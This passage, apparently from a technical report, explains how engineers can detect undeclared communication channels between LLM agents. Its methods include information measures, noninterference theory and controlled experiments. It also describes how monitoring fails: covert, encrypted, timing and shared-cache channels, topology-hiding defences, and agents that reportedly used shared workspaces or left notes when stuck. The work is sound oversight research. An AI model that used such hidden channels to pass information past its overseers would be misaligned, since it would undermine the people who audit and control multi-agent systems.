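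None of this adds an edge to the recovered graph, because neither agent changes what the other receives. R ⊆ D can therefore hold even when agents coordinate their actions. Learned couplings still matter to an engineer, who may mistake them for communication. They can also defeat the purpose of keeping two agents apart.

### How often copies agree

Suppose two copies of a model each pick one of ten meeting times. Each picks noon with probability 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine times, so each of those has probability 0.3/9 = 1/30. The probability that the copies agree is

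0.7² + 9 × (1/30)² = 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50

If both agents chose uniformly, they would agree in 10% of runs. An engineer who expected that rate and saw 50 agreements in 100 runs would suspect a hidden channel, even though the agents exchanged no message. The right baseline is Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the first and second agents pick option i when working alone. If the second agent ran on a model that preferred 3 p.m. as strongly as the first agent prefers a different time, this baseline would fall to about 6%.

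In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) estimated this kind of agreement for more than 20 models. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and ran each question 90 times. Their score multiplies the probability of agreement by the number of options, so choosing uniformly at random scores 1 and the two copies above would score 5. When told only to "pick" an answer, the models in the main comparison agreed more than people did. Their lead shrank when the instruction was to coordinate, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. Strong agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are trying to agree.

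Agreement was higher between models from the same family. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hayler and colleagues found a similar gap in simple games, where frontier agents coordinated well with copies of themselves and poorly with other models.

A shared habit can also create a channel. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store that the prompt described as part of each agent's own workspace. In one run, two agents computed the eighth term of two unrelated sequences, and both saved the result as `eighth_term`. The second entry overwrote the first, so the first agent got the other's number when it looked up the name. Neither prompt mentioned other agents, but this read is still an edge from the second agent to the first.

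### Errors that models share

Two models can agree because both are right, so wrong answers are more informative. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
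| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. Google's text-unicorn and another company's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Similar training data alone could hardly explain so much agreement. The two may share weights, so choosing models from different suppliers does not guarantee that the models are different.

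The random baseline probably exaggerates the effect. It assumes that every wrong answer is equally tempting, but many questions have a particularly tempting wrong answer that people tend to choose too. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and count as having made the same error. This could partly explain why more accurate models agree more.

An earlier analysis, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the errors had been random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied widely between that figure and 100%.

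*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities that have nothing to do with each other or with events. If half the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the errors still have a correlation of

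0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.8

where the first 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes.

Shared errors matter most for an agent that judges another's work. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked an error as correct whenever it made the same one. The Checker judges the Writer's work, so if both run on the same model, they may share a mistake that no check of channels will reveal.

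### Mutual information and transfer entropy

Statisticians have measures of dependence that don't require a record of messages. The mutual information of two quantities X and Y is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

summed over all pairs of values. It gives the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

The mutual information between the two copies' choices of meeting time is zero, even though they agree half the time. Learning that one copy picked noon leaves the other's probability of noon at 0.7. Suppose both copies read a public calendar that makes noon the favourite on half the days and 3 p.m. on the rest. They still agree 50% of the time, but the mutual information over all days is 0.31 bits. If the engineer computes it separately for each kind of day, it is zero again. The calendar is a common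 cause of both choices, and neither agent affects it.

Transfer entropy adds the order of events. In its simplest form it is

TE(X→Y) = I(Xₜ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ)

which is how much X's present value reveals about Y's next value beyond what Y's own present value reveals. Because it has a direction, it may seem well suited to finding edges.

Both measures can fail in either direction. Suppose a public bulletin carries "up" or "down" at random each day, and agents repeat it. In another case, agents A and B each send a random bit to agent C, which outputs the XOR of the two bits the next day (0 if they match, 1 if they differ).

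| Case | Channel between the two agents | Same-day mutual information | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and Checker both repeat today's bulletin | None | 1 bit | 0 |
| Researcher repeats it today, Checker tomorrow | None | 0 | 1 bit, Researcher to Checker |
| A sends a bit to C, which combines it with B's | A→C | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the Researcher's output predicts the Checker's perfectly, but only because the Researcher reads the bulletin first. Taking the bulletin into account would reduce the transfer entropy to zero, but an engineer can do that only if they know about the bulletin.

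In the XOR case, each pair of bits is independent, but A and B together determine C. If B's bit is known, A's bit reveals one bit about C. Encryption can produce the same pattern. If the Researcher combines each bit of a note with a random key bit, the result reveals nothing about the note to anyone without the key. An engineer who compared only pairs of records could miss the flow.

Testing larger groups would find dependence that tests on pairs miss, but ten agents form 1,013 groups of two or more. Small samples also bias estimates of mutual information upwards. Two agents that choose independently and uniformly among ten options will appear to share more than half a bit after 100 runs, because 100 runs are too few to cover the 100 possible pairs of choices evenly. An engineer can estimate this error by shuffling the order of one agent's recorded choices and repeating the calculation.

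A graph built from either measure can therefore include edges between agents that don't communicate and miss edges between agents that do. Each edge marks possible communication, and only an experiment that changes one agent's behaviour can distinguish communication from a common cause.

### Coordination in groups

Synergy is information that several sources provide only jointly, as in the XOR case. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for it in groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

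One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the separate guesses predict it:

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. A positive S suggests synergy. The test can miss synergy when agents duplicate one another, because the sum then counts the same information several times.

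Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Combining the p-values of all the groups gave a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, which can happen when many groups show a slight effect in the same direction. A second analysis, which corrected for small samples, also found positive values under every prompt. These results are evidence about the groups as a whole and would not help an engineer decide whether one particular system was coordinating.

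The prompt affected how the agents coordinated. The joint guesses of three agents clearly predicted the group's later error only when Riedl told agents to think about what others might do. The share of groups that solved the task did not differ significantly between prompts.

Riedl accurately describes the game as having no direct communication, but it has a channel in the sense used here. One agent's guess can change the feedback from "too high" to "too low", and all the others receive that feedback. The scoring program isn't an agent, so lifting the graph gives all 10 × 9 = 90 directed edges. The results therefore show that agents can coordinate through about one bit of shared feedback per round, not that they can coordinate without contact.

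Riedl repeated the tests with four other models. Three gave similar evidence of synergy, but the smallest, Llama 8B, largely failed to develop useful coordination. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) restate the original results but add no independent replication. They also note that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables. Researchers therefore have to use pairs, small groups or summary scores, which may miss the joint dependence they are looking for.

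### Inferring the graph from outputs

Agents' texts can also reveal who communicated with whom. In *CIA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a method for an outsider who can only send queries to a system and read its final answers. The method gets the system to include the intermediate agents' reasoning in its answer. It then converts each agent's text into a list of numbers and connects agents whose lists are similar. The order in which the texts appear determines the direction of each connection.

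Agents with the same model and task produce similar text even without contact, so the method first tries to remove whatever all the texts have in common. Wu and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real edge in the communication graph scores higher than a randomly chosen non-edge, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC averaged 0.87 over twelve combinations of tasks and graph designs, but fell to between 0.51 and 0.63 without the correction for shared features. In these systems, learned coupling made the communication graph almost undetectable by a simple comparison of texts.

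The graphs in the test were small and dense, which makes the accuracy harder to judge. In one set, systems of five agents had an average of 8.19 edges, out of at most ten possible in a graph without cycles. Someone who knew only the order in which the agents spoke could find every edge by connecting each agent to all later ones. This would give a precision of about 0.82 and an F1 of about 0.90, higher than the method's F1 of 0.77 on that set.

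The method also has trouble with cycles. In the example system, the Planner speaks before the Checker, so the method would report the declared edge Checker→Planner as Planner→Checker, an edge the design does not permit.

In *Web Weaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls one agent, knows which agents take part, and has labelled conversations from a comparable system. They train a program to identify a message's sender from its wording alone. It reached an F1 of 0.88 to 0.98 because the agents' roles gave them distinct styles, even though all agents in each system ran on the same model. The passive version of the attack reads only what the controlled agent receives and infers the rest of the communication graph with a model trained on known graphs. Its F1 for edges, ignoring direction, was 0.79 to 0.82.

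An auditor could use the sender-recognition step directly. If the cache holds an unsigned paragraph, a program trained on labelled messages could identify the Researcher as the likely author. The graph-completion step is much less suitable because it fills gaps with connections typical of other systems. An undeclared connection is likely to be unusual, so the completed graph may omit it.

Auditors who have the logs rarely need either method. Both are more useful when a supplier offers a system without access to its code or traces, though the supplier may have disguised the system. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) and *Illusion* both propose ways to do this. The method in *Illusion* adds messages that barely affect the result. In tests, these messages cut the F1 of the best-case version of Wu and colleagues' method from over 0.87 to 0.62.

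*Illusion* classes the added edges as fake, so reporting them lowers an inference method's measured accuracy. But the added messages reach their receivers, so an operator who installs this defence has to declare those edges.

### Messages made of numbers

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 also worked on agents that exchange lists of numbers instead of text. An agent may pass on its hidden states, the intermediate values that a model computes as it reads. It may instead pass on a key-value cache, which stores some of these values so that a model can continue from a text without rereading it.

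The edge can be checked as before, because a log can show that the Researcher sent the Writer a cache even if nobody can read the cache. Rules about order and membership still apply, as do labels that record where data came from.

Checking the content is much harder, because neither a reviewer nor a model that judges text can read the numbers. The numbers can also hold far more information than words. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 bits for one word from a vocabulary of 100,000. The state may carry much less useful information than that, but an auditor can't assume so.

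An auditor can still test whether a message carries a particular fact. Suppose half the patients in a set of hospital files died. The auditor trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether each patient died from the numbers the Researcher sends. If the probe is right 90% of the time on new files, the messages carry at least 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits about the outcome. If it does no better than a coin toss, the Researcher may still be passing on the fact, either in a form the probe can't learn or in one that is readable only in combination with another message.

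Carrying a fact is different from using it. Lowe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2019 for agents that learn their own signals, as Abrahamsson and colleagues recount. Positive signalling means that a message carries information about its sender. Positive listening means that the message changes what its receiver does. Lowe and colleagues showed that signalling can occur without listening. In the notation used above, let M be the message and O what the sender has observed:

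- Signalling: I(M;O) > 0.
- Listening: for some messages m and m′, the receiver's actions have different probabilities when the engineer delivers m than when the engineer delivers m′, with everything else the same.

The probe measures signalling, so to measure listening the engineer has to replace the message, as Li and colleagues did with filler text. Their score counts only changes in accuracy, so it would miss a message that changed the Writer's wording but left the answer correct.

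The run with the two `eighth_term` entries shows that access alone doesn't establish dependence. The first agent read the value 77, which the other agent had written, noted that it was incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. A log would correctly record a flow between the agents, but the answer did not change.

A minor detail in a prompt's wording, like the difficulty of the tasks in OpenAI's tests, can determine whether agents use a channel that is open to them. The standard prompt included an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. With that instruction, at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry in all 50 runs. Without it, this happened in one run of 50. A second, independently written version of the software gave the same counts.

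## Testing by experiment whether anything else flows

Replacing one message with filler shows whether its receiver uses it. An engineer can test whether anything reaches the receiver by another route by replacing every declared message at once and checking whether one agent still affects another. This can reveal a channel that nobody thought to list or record. The experiment rests on definitions that security researchers developed in the 1980s for operating systems that had to keep programs with different secrets apart.

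### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates it for a machine that takes actions from several parties and returns an output for each action. One party does not interfere with another if none of its actions can change the outputs the other later sees.

The exact definition compares two sequences of actions. Let α be any sequence, and let purge(α, v) be what remains after deleting every action by a party that must not affect v. The system is secure if, for every α and every later action a by v,

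output of a after α = output of a after purge(α, v)

This also covers changes of input. If the Researcher opens file A in one run and file B in another, purging deletes either action and leaves the same sequence, so the Checker must see the same thing in both runs.

The definition is too strong for the example system. Suppose three things happen before the Checker opens the draft:

- r₁: the Researcher reads a file and sends notes to the Writer.
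- w: the Writer sends a draft to the Checker.
- r₂: the Researcher puts a further note in the cache.

The design has no edge Researcher→Checker, so purging deletes r₁ and r₂ but keeps w. Without r₁ the Writer has no notes, so the Checker sees a different draft and the system counts as insecure. This is a false alarm, because r₁ affected the Checker only through declared channels. Declaring Researcher→Checker would remove the false alarm but also permit the flow through the cache.

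Rushby met the same dilemma in a device that encrypts network traffic. Readable messages enter on its "red" side and leave for the network on its "black" side. The message bodies pass through an encryption unit, while the headers, which the network has to read, pass through a bypass. The black side necessarily depends on the red side, since all its data comes from there, but it should do so only through those two components.

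Rushby argues that the 1982 definition makes sense only for transitive policies, in which if A may affect B and B may affect C, then A may affect C. He proves that every such policy amounts to a scheme of security clearances. In the example, the loop of declared edges would give all four agents the same clearance, so no edge could count as a violation.

### The intransitive version

Haigh and Young solved this problem in 1986 and 1987 by deleting fewer actions. Under their definition, an action stays in the sequence if later actions could have carried its effect to the observer along declared connections.

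The engineer finds which actions stay by working backwards from the observation. Let S be the set of agents whose actions may still affect the Checker. At first, S contains only the Checker. An action stays if its agent is in S or has a declared edge to a member of S, and the engineer then adds that agent to S.

| Action, from last to first | Declared edge to a member of S | Result | S afterwards |
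|---|---|---|---|
| r₂: Researcher puts a note in the cache | None | Deleted | Checker |
| w: Writer sends the draft | Writer→Checker | Kept | Checker, Writer |
| r₁: Researcher sends notes to the Writer | Researcher→Writer | Kept | Checker, Writer, Researcher |

The Checker must therefore see the same thing with or without r₂. If it can find the extra note in the cache, the system correctly fails the test. The relay through the Writer passes the test.

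This is almost the claim R ⊆ D, but it can miss an undeclared flow. Suppose the cache held the extra note until the Writer's next action, then released it to the Checker. A Writer action would follow r₂, so r₂ would stay in the sequence and its effect would be permitted, even though the Writer never handled the note. An experiment can detect such a flow by fixing what the Writer sends.

### What a single run cannot show

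Suppose the Checker approves a draft on a day when the Researcher's confidential file reports a death. In one possible system, the Checker would have approved the draft whatever the file contained. In another, it approves only when the file reports a death. The recorded run is the same in both, which is why no monitor can certify from it that nothing flowed:

1. "Nothing flows from the Researcher to the Checker" means that changing only the Researcher's private input would leave the Checker's view unchanged.
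2. Testing this requires two runs that differ only in that input.
3. A monitor sees one run, because the Researcher had only one input that day.
4. The same run can occur in a system with the flow and in a system without it.

Any verdict based on that run alone is therefore wrong for one of the two systems. The run could still prove that a flow exists if, for example, it showed the Checker opening the notes.

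*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes this distinction. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because one can judge each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each described by all the runs it can produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, because a run is acceptable only if the system can also produce a matching run without the secret actions.

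*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows why secrecy can't be expressed as a trace property, a condition that each run satisfies or violates on its own. Removing some of a system's possible runs can't violate a trace property, because every remaining run already satisfied it, but it can violate secrecy. If any secret input can occur with any public output, the output reveals nothing about the secret. If the only runs left are those in which the output repeats the secret, anyone who sees the output learns the secret.

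Developers of agents can create a leak by accident when they switch to a new model version or make the model's choices less random, even if the change only removes some of the earlier behaviour. They therefore need to repeat the test after such a change, even if every new run looks like one they have seen before.

McLean also notes that noninterference does not apply directly to systems with random behaviour, which includes most agents. Asking which outcomes remain *possible* would be too weak. A Checker that accepts a draft 60% of the time with one confidential file and 46% of the time with another can accept or reject it in both cases. The test has to compare probabilities instead:

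P(y | x, m) = P(y | x′, m)

where y is what the Checker sees or does, x and x′ are two private inputs of the Researcher, and m is a fixed set of declared messages.

### Monitoring a stricter rule

One could reply that a monitor doesn't have to test noninterference itself. It can enforce a stricter rule about who may access what, and Clarkson and Schneider class access control as a trace property. Rushby proves that such a rule can be enough. In his model, the system consists of named objects that hold values, and the rule is that for every object n,

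if u may alter n and v may observe n, then u→v is declared

This rule is the comparison of M and R entries from the shared resource matrix, now with a proof that it guarantees the intransitive version. It is stricter than necessary, because it bars the Checker from opening any file the Researcher can alter, even one whose contents would make no difference. But a monitor can enforce it one access at a time.

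The proof depends on three assumptions about how the system behaves:

- An agent's outputs depend only on objects that it may observe.
- When an action changes an object, the new value depends only on objects that the acting agent may observe.
- An action changes only objects that the acting agent may alter.

These assumptions hold only if the list of objects is complete. If the Checker can measure a delay that depends on the Researcher's activity, its view depends on something outside the list and the proof no longer applies. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, recalls telling a colleague around 1976 that timing channels on the Multics operating system were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later the colleague showed him text typed into one process appearing in another. The processes communicated by making the machine fetch pages of memory and timing the fetches.

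The list can also omit the access rules. According to Rushby, an influential earlier model left out the tables that record who may access what, and two of its operations for changing those tables allowed insecure flows. An agent that can grant or withdraw access to a folder could likewise signal by changing that access.

In *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, Browne observes that examining channels one at a time makes it hard to judge how thorough an analysis is. He proposes calling a set of channels complete if, operating together, they can produce the largest possible covert flow out of the system. This definition is exact, but an engineer would have to know the maximum flow to apply it.

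Even a very thorough proof leaves something out. *seL4*, a paper on the operating-system kernel of that name, reports a proof that the kernel enforces a variant of intransitive noninterference. The proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine are correct, and the paper discusses covert channels that the proof does not cover. An experiment measures the effect of one agent on another, whatever carries that effect, so it doesn't need a list of objects.

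### Cutting the declared connections

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed a way to check whether two programs have any channel besides the permitted ones. Suppose program A writes to a shared object X and program B reads it. The analyst replaces X with two separate objects, so that A writes to X1 and B reads X2, and nothing passes between them through X. If A and B are now isolated, X was their only channel.

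This helps because it is easier to verify that a system has no channels at all than that it has only the permitted ones. Rushby concedes that the argument is indirect, because the analyst proves something about the altered system and infers something about the original. He considers it sound if the analyst completely understands how the two systems differ. In 1992 he added that later work had found this way of verifying permitted channels subtly flawed, although the method for proving complete isolation had held up well. An experiment based on the same idea can therefore give evidence but not proof.

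In the example, simply cutting Writer→Checker would leave the Checker with nothing to judge. The engineer can instead supply recorded messages at the receiving end of each cut:

1. Record a normal run, including every declared message and its delivery time.
2. Prepare two confidential files, A and B, that only the Researcher can open. For instance, A reports that a treatment was safe, and B reports that patients died.
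3. Before each test run, restore the whole system, including the cache, to the same starting state. Choose A or B at random for the Researcher.
4. Let all four agents work, but discard their declared messages and deliver the recorded ones at the recorded times.
5. Save the Checker's verdict and everything its tools return to it.

The engineer has to fix all five declared channels. If only the Writer's message to the Checker were fixed, the Researcher could change what the Writer does, and the Writer could then affect the Checker through the cache. The difference would still reveal an undeclared channel, but that channel might run from the Writer to the Checker, not directly from the Researcher. The engineer also has to fix the delivery times, because a delay can carry information.

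If the Checker behaves differently with A and B, something other than a declared message carried the difference. Random assignment rules out a common cause if the engineer treats both groups of runs alike. The result doesn't identify the route, which may pass through a third agent over two undeclared edges. To find it, the engineer can apply Rushby's cut to a suspected part of the route, for example by giving the Checker a separate cache, and then repeat the experiment. If the difference disappears, the cache was part of the route.

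Such a difference also doesn't show that any agent meant to communicate. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2010) makes the general point that interference alone does not characterise deliberate information flow.

The design resembles a technique in formal verification called self-composition. Fred Schneider, in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, describes how, for some hyperproperties, it replaces the original system with a derived one that the analyst can check for an ordinary property. The experiment similarly treats two runs as a pair. If the runs differ only in the file, comparing them can show that the Checker's view depends on it, which a single recorded run cannot show.

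### How small an effect the test can find

Suppose the engineer makes 200 runs with each file. The Checker accepts the draft in 120 runs with file A (60%) and 92 runs with file B (46%). Over all 400 runs, the share of acceptances is p = 0.53, so

z = (0.60 − 0.46) / √(2 × 0.53 × 0.47 / 200) ≈ 2.8

Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one experiment in 200, so this is good evidence of an undeclared flow. The size of the difference is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 24 percentage points.

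Equal counts would be weaker evidence. If the Checker accepted 106 drafts in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±10 points. Before the experiment, the engineer can also calculate how likely it is to detect a true difference of a given size. With acceptance rates near 50% and the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the results are:

| True difference | Chance that 200 runs per file detect it | Runs per file needed for an 80% chance |
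|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98% | about 100 |
| 14 points | 80% | about 200 |
| 10 points | 52% | about 390 |
| 5 points | 17% | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | 5% | about 39,000 |

An experiment with 200 runs per file can therefore easily miss differences smaller than about 14 points. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs.

A more sensitive measure than acceptance can eliminate most of these runs. The engineer could put an invented patient number in the confidential file and search for it in everything the Checker receives or writes. The number should never appear unless there is a channel, so a single appearance is strong evidence of one. If the number gets through in 3% of runs, 100 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once, whereas detecting a 3-percentage-point change in acceptance would take about 4,400 runs per file. The search misses flows that don't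 reproduce the number, such as a delay or a vague warning, so it should supplement the comparison of verdicts.

The meaning of a negative result also depends on what the experiment measures. Verdicts can be equal even if the Checker reads the notes every time, as long as it ignores them. Comparing what the Checker's tools return would reveal that it reads them.

### Experiments on messages between language-model agents

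The MESA study is a large set of interventions of this kind. Li and colleagues replaced the messages on one edge at a time with plausible falsehoods, written by the same language model that ran the agents in that run. The receiver and all later agents then worked as usual. They kept the task, the model, the arrangement of agents and the intended wrong outcome the same for every edge, so that the results would reflect where the false information entered.

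In the customer-service system, the falsehoods turned about 35% of correct results into wrong ones when the agents formed a chain, but only about 10% when every agent was connected to every other. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra paths, which give agents more chances to correct an error.

An engineer searching for undeclared channels has to hold the messages on all declared edges constant at once. Cutting only one edge in a well-connected system may change little, because the same information arrives on other declared edges. The fixed messages can also hide the effect of a weak undeclared one. For example, if the recorded draft is so poor that the Checker always rejects it, the Researcher's notes can't lower the acceptance rate. If the Checker accepts the draft about half the time, the rate can rise or fall.

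Li and colleagues also corrupted several edges at once, choosing them by MESA's ranking or at random:

| Edges corrupted | Highest-ranked edges | Random edges | Lowest-ranked edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 35% | about 26% |
| 3 | 46% | 39% | about 28% |
| 5 | 47% | 50% | 42% |

The percentages are the shares of correct results that became wrong. With two corrupted edges, the choice of edges changed this share by more than 20 percentage points. With five, the choice mattered less, partly because two of the eight arrangements had five edges or fewer, so every choice included all of them.

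These effects are large, but they come from messages written to cause a wrong outcome. A stray note in a cache may have a much smaller effect. If an undeclared channel shifted the Checker's acceptance rate by seven points, about the largest average effect in the study's debates, an experiment with 200 runs per file would miss it about seven times in ten.

Li and colleagues discarded one measure that may suit this purpose better than accuracy. It scores how much the receiver's response to the real message differs in meaning from its response to filler. They dropped it because it barely helped to predict successful attacks, but it is useful for testing channels because it registers a change in the receiver even when the final result stays correct. The engineer would have to compare responses within each group as well as between the groups, because sampled text varies even when the input is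 the same.

All these interventions were on declared edges, so they show how much agents depend on permitted messages but not whether other channels exist. The whole study took about 240,000 task runs and 8,100 GPU-hours, which gives an idea of the scale of such experiments.

### Unnatural messages, noise and many pairs

Fixed messages can make agents behave unusually. If the Researcher reports that patients died and the recorded reply congratulates it on a safe treatment, the Researcher may stop working or look for another way to report the deaths. A difference in the Checker's view between the two groups would still prove that an undeclared channel exists, because the Checker received the same declared messages in both. But a test that finds no difference could miss a channel, because agents that have stopped cooperating may not use one they would normally use.

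The engineer can reduce this problem by replaying messages from matched runs. This means recording one run of the same task with file A and one with file B, then testing all four combinations:

| | Messages recorded with A | Messages recorded with B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher has file A | Matched | Mismatched |
| Researcher has file B | Mismatched | Matched |

Any difference between the rows within a column comes from an undeclared route. Differences between columns within a row are permitted, because the declared messages cause them. The matched cell in each column is an almost normal run. If the Researcher's log looks ordinary in the matched cells but strange in the mismatched ones, finding no difference between the rows is less trustworthy.

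A larger sample can deal with random variation in the models' answers, but slow changes over time are a more serious problem. If the engineer runs all the A tests on Monday and all the B tests on Tuesday, a busier server or an updated model could produce a difference even if there is no channel. Running the A and B tests in random order prevents this. The engineer can also split the A runs into two random groups and compare them with each other. If comparisons like this give "significant" differences much more often than 5% of the time, something in the procedure is wrong.

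Using 200 different drafts, each once with A and once with B, is better than repeating one draft 200 times because it covers more situations. Comparing the two verdicts on each draft also removes the variation caused by differences in draft quality.

Testing more pairs also raises the chance of a false alarm. The example has seven undeclared pairs, and a system of ten agents with 12 declared edges has 78. Testing 78 pairs at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms even if no undeclared channel existed. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the engineer can divide the 5% by the number of tests. For seven pairs, this raises the required z from 1.96 to about 2.7, so the result of 2.8 is still significant. For 78 pairs, the required z is about 3.4, so the same result would only be a reason to test that pair again with new runs.

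One experiment can observe every receiver at once, so the number of runs grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Varying each of ten agents' inputs in turn takes ten experiments. With two inputs per agent and 200 runs per input, that is 4,000 runs, whereas testing the 78 pairs separately would take 31,200.

### Channels that agents seek only when stuck

The traffic in OpenAI's repository suggests that an agent may use an undeclared channel only when it can't finish its task any other way. Testing it on more easy tasks would not reveal such a channel.

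The engineer therefore has to create conditions in which an agent would look for help. In the example, the recorded draft could include a quotation that the Checker has no permitted way to verify, taken from a document in the Researcher's private file. The Checker would then have a reason to search the cache. Some runs should also give the Researcher a task it can't complete alone.

If the engineer restores the system before every run, the experiment will also miss habits that agents would take several runs to develop, such as leaving notes for one another, as OpenAI's agents did. As with recorded runs, the engineer can treat several days of work as a single run, but the sample will then be much smaller.

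The experiment can also miss a channel if the two files don't differ in the property that the channel carries. For example, if the Researcher's activity slows the shared server only when a file is very long, two files of equal length will give equal results. To reduce this risk, the engineer can use several pairs of files that differ in content, length, and the amount of work they cause.

Finally, the engineer can test the experiment on a channel they know exists. They might give both agents access to a folder, leave the Checker to discover it, and repeat all the runs. If the comparison still finds no difference, either the agents didn't use the folder or the measurements missed it. Either way, the earlier finding of no difference is only weak evidence against channels that nobody planted.
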